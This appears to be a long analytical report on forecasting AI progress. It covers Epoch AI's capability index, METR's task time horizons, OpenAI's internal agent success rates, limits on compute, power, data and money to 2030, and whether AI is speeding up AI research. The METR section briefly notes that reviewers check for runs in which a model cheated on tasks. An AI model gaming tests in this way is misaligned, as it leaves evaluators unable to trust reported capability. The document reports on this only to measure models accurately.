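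Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. To make the index concrete, Epoch AI converts it back into expected scores on each benchmark. On FrontierMath, for example, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and solved 8% of the problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini at about 142 solved 19%.

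The best score on the index has followed a fairly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and projects a best score of about 170 for January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. An earlier analysis looked for the date when the slope changed. It found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses amount to roughly a doubling. (Anthropic's AECI has steepened again since, to 1.9 times its historical rate by METR's estimate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).)

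The slope changed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI's scores suggest why. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. Over the following year, the best score without reasoning rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The slow slope is therefore an average over a period of almost no progress and a year of fast progress, and part of the change in 2024 was progress resuming. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points in either direction, so some of the standstill may be noise.

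For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, worked best for the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of these measures, so the report gives no precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on that kind of setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

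The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement between three unrelated measures would be. The ECI also has no natural unit. Which steps on it count as equal depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI chose, so a doubled slope doesn't show that models are becoming useful twice as fast.

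### Measuring difficulty in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

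METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The test has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All are self-contained, and a program can check the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-curve to the results:

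chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
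|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve is so shallow that the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. At 99%, it would be about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short. A 50% average also hides differences between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third every time, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

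In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Most later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, enlarged set of January 2026 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
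| 2024 only | 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update, with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January. METR thought the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different quantities, but the long-run doubling time hardly changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5.

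The level became much harder to measure in 2026, because the best models could do nearly every task in the test. To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. It had few tasks long enough for that, and for many of those it had only guesses of how long a person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the original rate. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

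METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, addresses this problem by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

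The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to software and similar work with a checkable result. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

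### What a trend line against the date leaves out

Both measures track capability over time, which makes them weaker evidence than a scaling law even when the line is just as straight. In a scaling experiment, researchers vary the amount of compute, keep the recipe fixed and measure the loss. A trend over time doesn't isolate one cause in this way, because developers spend more money, install better chips, improve their recipes and hire more people over the same period.

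If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 14 points to the ECI, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the index rises by 14 points a year. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the index would rise by less than 7 points, even though the relation between compute and capability would be the same. The trend can also stay straight while its causes change, for example if faster improvement in training recipes offsets slower growth in compute. Extending the line therefore requires assumptions about future budgets and discoveries as well as about learning algorithms.

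The record also cannot rule out a ceiling. METR does not fit an S-curve to the horizons over time because a ceiling cannot be located from data that show no sign of slowing. The same is true of data from the early part of an RL run.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations from benchmarks, and scenarios such as AI 2027, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Naam estimated time horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. When both figures were for the same model, the estimated horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.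 These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam used OpenAI's reports on its own researchers and Google's model card (a technical description) for Gemini 4 Argon. The two companies' figures are close, so an oddity in one company's data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company measures coding agents' success. An AI classifier examines the tasks that researchers gave the agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person, and determines whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. The headline figures in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, count only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives results for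 two task lengths, and fitting a curve like METR's to them provides a rough check on Naam.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon implied by the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon implied by the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last row is approximate because it extends the curve far below two hours, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes and supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The same data give a 50% horizon of more than two hours, which doubled about every five months. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to be improving quickly when measured at a 50% success rate, but hardly at all at 80%.

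OpenAI's internal horizons and METR's also measure different things. METR's contractors start with little or no knowledge of the code, so a two-hour METR task is one that would take a new hire two hours. A researcher who knows the project might need half an hour for the same work. If OpenAI's classifier bases its time estimates on such a researcher, agents at OpenAI will appear to have a shorter horizon even if they are just as capable.

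OpenAI also counts a task as a failure for this purpose if a person had to step in. That is reasonable for a measure of automation, but some interventions may only clarify a vague request, and METR writes its tasks to avoid such vagueness. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

Naam's critics have objected that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. Suppose one task in ten is impossible for any agent, for example because data is missing. An agent then needs to succeed on 89% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly three, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. A comparison at 80% is therefore especially sensitive to flaws in the tasks.

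Naam's larger ratios also rely on a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which looks too long. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. This is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so METR's measurement supports a ratio near 33 rather than 133.

The factor of 33 compares two different quantities, so it doesn't measure an error in METR's test. But most of the differences are features of real jobs, such as unwritten knowledge, vague requests and projects that can't succeed. OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence of whether AI can replace a researcher. METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when the whole result is scored instead of only what automatic checks cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2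 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A fixed set of tasks has an advantage for tracking progress over time. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. Its figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents handle well. Success rates also vary widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users.

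### From a gap in level to a delay

All of these measures that cover more than one date show improvement. The ECI frontier and METR's horizon have risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Growth rates differ, and tend to be lower where the work must be right nearly every time. The task lengths that AI can handle differ far more, from a few minutes to a working week.

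The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it stays the same size. If benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those in real work, and both grow at the same rate, real work is about five doublings behind. That is a delay of a year and a half at METR's latest estimate of the growth rate, and nearly three years at its original estimate. A forecast based on the benchmark would then predict the right capabilities, but too early.

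If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it. OpenAI's evidence on this is mixed. The 50% horizon implied by its figures doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. On those numbers, agents are catching up quickly in work where a person checks the result and can discard half the attempts, and much more slowly in work that nobody has time to check.

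## Projections of compute, data, power and money

A scaling law predicts the loss that a given amount of compute will produce, but not whether anyone will have that compute. Extrapolating the capability trends also assumes that compute will keep growing, because those trends come from years in which developers' compute multiplied every year. Whether that growth can continue depends on chip factories, power lines, the supply of written text and investors' willingness to keep funding it.

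### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examines four things that might stop this growth. It estimates the supply of each in 2030 from suppliers' plans and past growth, then the share one developer could get, and then how large a training run that share would support.

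| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity at several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | (see below) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

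The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Latency is the delay as signals pass through a model's layers and between chips. Each training step has to finish before the next begins, so latency limits the number of steps in a run of fixed length.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electricity would be the first constraint, followed by the supply of chips.

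The researchers estimated the electricity needed by scaling up from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 chips that drew about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but they expected chips to become four times as efficient, a more compact number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

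In the supply projection, US data-centre capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW for the run.

This calculation assigns AI the leftover capacity, so the result is very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows. If it grew 10% a year instead of 15%, total capacity would reach about 71 GW, and the largest run would get less than 3 GW.

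### Where compute stands in late 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives almost exactly that figure for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The same growth rate gives about 3 × 10²⁷ by late 2026. Either someone has trained a model that large without disclosing it, or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend. It is quite possible that they have fallen behind, given McCandlish's remark that most of 2026's Claude models each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

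Computing sites are becoming large enough for training runs well beyond Grok 4's. Epoch AI found that the most computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since 2024, and expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so 1.1 million would support a run of about 10²⁸, or 20 times Grok 4's. Developers also need their chips for experiments and for customers. By one estimate from Epoch AI, training, experiments and answering questions each took about a third of AI's electricity.

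Planned sites grow more slowly than the trend of doubling every seven months, which would put the largest site at about 6.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. The largest that Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, though the list may be missing some sites. Even if the computing power of the largest site only doubled every year from now on, it would pass 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2030.

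The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028. The 2024 study estimated that the world would need about that many for one laboratory to have 20 million, so its chip forecast looks cautious.

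The leading laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world's total only for a while. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If they started with a quarter of the total and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it within three years. Their compute could therefore grow no faster than the total from about 2028.

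A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times the size of the largest known run. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level. By the GPT-3 formula, the 400-fold increase would lower the loss by a quarter, about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

### Memory and electricity

In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. Epoch AI cited forecasts that production of this memory would grow 45% to 60% a year, and noted that much of the increase was coming from manufacturers converting capacity previously used for ordinary memory.

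By late 2026 phone and computer buyers were paying for that conversion. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% this year, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). So far AI companies have outbid other buyers. But taking the other half would only double their supply, enough for about nine months of growth if memory needs rise in step with computing power. Further growth would have to come from new factories.

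Electricity is harder to divert. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Use would therefore grow 15% to 16% a year, close to the rate the 2024 study assumed for the United States.

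AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected increase, or an average of about 44 GW of extra demand. The world's AI chips already required more than 10 GW at the start of 2026. If computing per watt improves by 30% to 40% a year, the agency's projection would allow AI compute to roughly double each year until 2030, which is slower than the present growth of 2.5-fold a year.

Whether the largest run is possible also depends on how efficiently the chips use power. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 GW of capacity when Epoch AI described it. At that ratio, 20 million H100 equivalents would need 31 GW. Efficiency would have to improve fourfold to bring this down to the 8 GW that the 2024 study estimated one company could get. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months and the record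 for compute every seven, which implies that efficiency rises about 1.4-fold a year. A fourfold gain would then take four years, until about 2030, with little time to spare.

The main difficulty in supplying power is the grid, rather than generation. Epoch AI found that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years, and that paying for all their own power supply would cost AI developers about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But new transmission lines take about ten years in the United States, new plants have recently waited about five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. The International Energy Agency lists similar limits and notes that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support.

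Local opposition is a newer obstacle. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

### When the text runs out

In the best-known estimate, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers will have used all public human text between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards finds the same range in a discussion of "peak data" in the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

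Projections of when training text will run out compare the stock of text with the growth of training sets. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, but that the usable stock could be as low as 100 trillion, counting only existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion, including private data. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split it equally between model size and data, training sets double every year. At that rate they would reach 100 trillion tokens in early 2027, 500 trillion in 2029 and 3,000 trillion in 2032.

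A thirtyfold uncertainty about the stock of text therefore changes the date it runs out by only five years. Training on 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes twice as much text for the same compute, which brings the date forward by a year. Discarding 85% of the text as low quality, the share discarded in building one public dataset, brings it forward by nearly three years.

Training on the same text more than once would delay the point at which text runs out. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, which gains almost two years. Images and video might help too, though nobody knows how much a model learns about language or reasoning from them. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is more than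 400 trillion tokens.

Developers can also have models write new text. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in programming and mathematics, because a program can discard the wrong answers. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full synthetic training set would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. In its example, an existing model uses ten times its usual compute on each answer, which raises the quality of its writing to that of a model with ten times the training compute, and a new model then trains on that writing. Epoch left synthetic data out of its totals because nobody had shown that this works for pretraining at the largest scale. Training on too much model-written text can degrade a model, and an imperfect checker lets some mistakes through no matter how many answers it checks.

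Commissioned writing can't add much to the volume of training data. If 10,000 people each wrote 500 words an hour for a working year of 2,000 hours, they would produce 10 billion words, about a thousandth of the largest training set of 2024. Commissioned writing is useful for covering subjects that the web covers badly. Licensing deals with publishers have a similar use.

RL also avoids the shortage of text, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it is limited by the supply of tasks whose results a program can mark reliably. These tasks are plentiful in mathematics and software and much rarer elsewhere, so a shift from text to RL would probably make progress less even across subjects. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress on a particular date, but each substitute costs more or covers less than the web did.

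### Spending and what it buys

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrowing or outside investors. Investment in AI data centres and equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026.

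After examining Anthropic's finances in August, Epoch AI thought lack of funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A single large project also looks affordable. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion. But if Anthropic's annual spending quadrupled every year from $40 billion, it would reach about $10 trillion in late 2030, around a third of current US GDP, so its growth has to slow well before then, whatever investors think of AI.

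In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord asks whether the money spent on scaling buys enough improvement. He takes OpenAI's 2020 scaling curve and measures accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required then rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 10% improvement takes nearly seven times the compute and a doubling takes a million times. Computer scientists usually regard a method whose compute requirements grow this fast as a failure. Better training methods have mostly reduced the compute needed at each level of accuracy without changing how steeply it rises. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the error again would take another millionfold increase, and that the halving after that would probably be "game over".

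Paradoxically, the same curve led Amodei and others to scale up as fast as they could. Ord explains that they saw how much more they could spend. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the reward might be a system that could do more than half of all human work. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, developers can keep scaling until chips, power or data run out. Ord adds that they may build systems able to improve themselves before then.

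Much of the disagreement is about which part of the loss to count. Ord's millionfold figure is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. By the published 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase halves Chinchilla's excess loss above that floor. The two figures describe much the same kind of curve, and neither measures what the improvement is worth to a customer. On a long task, a few more percentage points of accuracy at each step can more than triple the success rate, and a buyer might pay many times more for the better model. Whether scaling is worth the money therefore depends on the revenue it produces.

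### The AI100 panel's doubts

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. The November 2026 panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but concludes that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). Constantin attributes these limits to a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

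The panel argues that the inputs have become scarce and expensive and that the returns don't yet justify the cost, since AI's economic effects don't show up in national statistics or company returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel writes. It doesn't claim in either argument that the scaling laws have failed. The lack of returns is a serious objection to spending that grows fourfold a year, because investors will eventually want revenue that grows as fast. Enough revenue would answer that objection, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the loss curve flattened.

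The panel's proposed solution, longer reasoning, also needs chips because it uses more compute on every question. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better software and hardware have helped somewhat, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Those who see no plateau point to supply trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from the trend are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could push progress above the trend. Raschka argues that pretraining has not plateaued, citing loss, which has fallen quickly at OpenAI in 2026. The two sides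 partly agree, since even the AI100 panel thinks that if the current pace continues, the next five years will be as surprising as the last five.

### If the inputs slow down after 2030

Very few of these projections extend past 2030, and several sources of growth will be running out around then. The leading laboratories' share of the world's AI chips can't exceed 100%, and their spending can't keep quadrupling. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year.

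Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until then, fourfold from more compute and 2.5-fold from better recipes. The table shows what happens if compute growth then drops to 1.4-fold a year. In the last row, recipe gains also slow, to an invented 1.5-fold a year, because researchers have less new compute for experiments.

| | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
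|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10 times | 2 years |
| Compute slows | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Compute and recipes slow | 2.1 times | 6.2 years |

A forecaster who expects superintelligence at 100 million times today's effective compute would put it eight years away under steady growth. If the slowdown begins after four years, the estimate rises to about 11 years when only compute growth slows, and about 16 when algorithmic progress slows too. A forecaster who thinks 10,000 times is enough would still put it four years away, because effective compute would reach that level before the slowdown took effect.

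A forecast that assumes steady growth is therefore most likely to be wrong if its predicted date is well after 2030. Because of the slowdown, AI's yearly chance of reaching any particular level of capability is also highest in the next few years, while compute is still growing quickly. If AI has not reached that level by about 2030, each later year brings a smaller increase in scale and so a smaller chance of reaching it, unless better methods make up the difference.

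## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

If growth in chips and spending slows around 2030, better methods will have to make up the difference, and AI systems may find them. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term recursive self-improvement to any process in which each AI system helps to create the next, even if people still do almost all the work. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense has begun, since AI agents already write much of the leading laboratories' code. Forecasts depend on whether their help raises the speed of progress once or keeps raising it.

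### When progress feeds on itself

Forethought uses the term "software feedback loop" for AI improving the algorithms, data and post-training of its successors. The standard model of this loop assumes a fixed stock of chips and depends on one number, r, the number of times software efficiency (the capability developers get from each unit of compute) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

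Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency once requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, so effort also accumulates twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

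The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | the same time | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as researchers used up the possible improvements. The model can only be used to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down while r stays roughly constant.

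Estimating r means comparing past gains in efficiency with past growth in research effort, which is hard to measure. In Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, image recognition became 25 times as efficient, or 4.6 doublings, while investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion, or 2.5 doublings. This puts r at about 1.8 if investment tracked research effort, but just below 1 if the effort that went into image recognition grew 30-fold. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

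A serious objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and more AI labour doesn't supply it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI progress:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling labour then makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Putting this into the model changes the ratio to 2^(1/r − 0.55), so r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to speed up. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. More efficient methods also let some experiments use less compute, which would offset part of this difference. Laboratories' compute is also growing, threefold a year by Kwa's estimate, which by this formula is enough to raise research speed about 1.6-fold a year with no extra labour.

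AI can still speed up research when r is low, but the extra speed fades unless something outside the feedback loop, such as more chips or more staff, sustains it.

### How much faster researchers work

The most striking figure from Anthropic is that, in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa tried to convert this into research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, then gives

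research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.83, times the output. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it depends much more on whether each line of code still contributes as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, which adds little to output. Kwa settles on 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree.

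Surveys of researchers have their own problems. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) judged an Anthropic staff survey from February to be weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. A later Anthropic survey put the median gain in output at fourfold, and 4 of 18 respondents thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. METR (2026) considers such answers useful but hard to turn into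 a measure of acceleration.

By Greenblatt's formula, research goes 1.77 times as fast when researchers get 2.83 times as much done, and they would need to get 3.5 times as much done to double its speed. Large gains in individual productivity were therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of research.

AI could also ease the shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. If researchers using AI learned as much from half the experimental compute, that would be equivalent to doubling their compute, and by Greenblatt's formula research would go about 1.4 times as fast.

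### METR's study inside Anthropic

None of this evidence shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR investigated that question at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models and worked from Anthropic's records of them.

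Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability score, the AECI.

| Analysis | Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
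| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The bottom of that range would mean hardly any acceleration. The figure is lower with all developers' models, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the earlier scores were too low, they make the acceleration look larger than it was.

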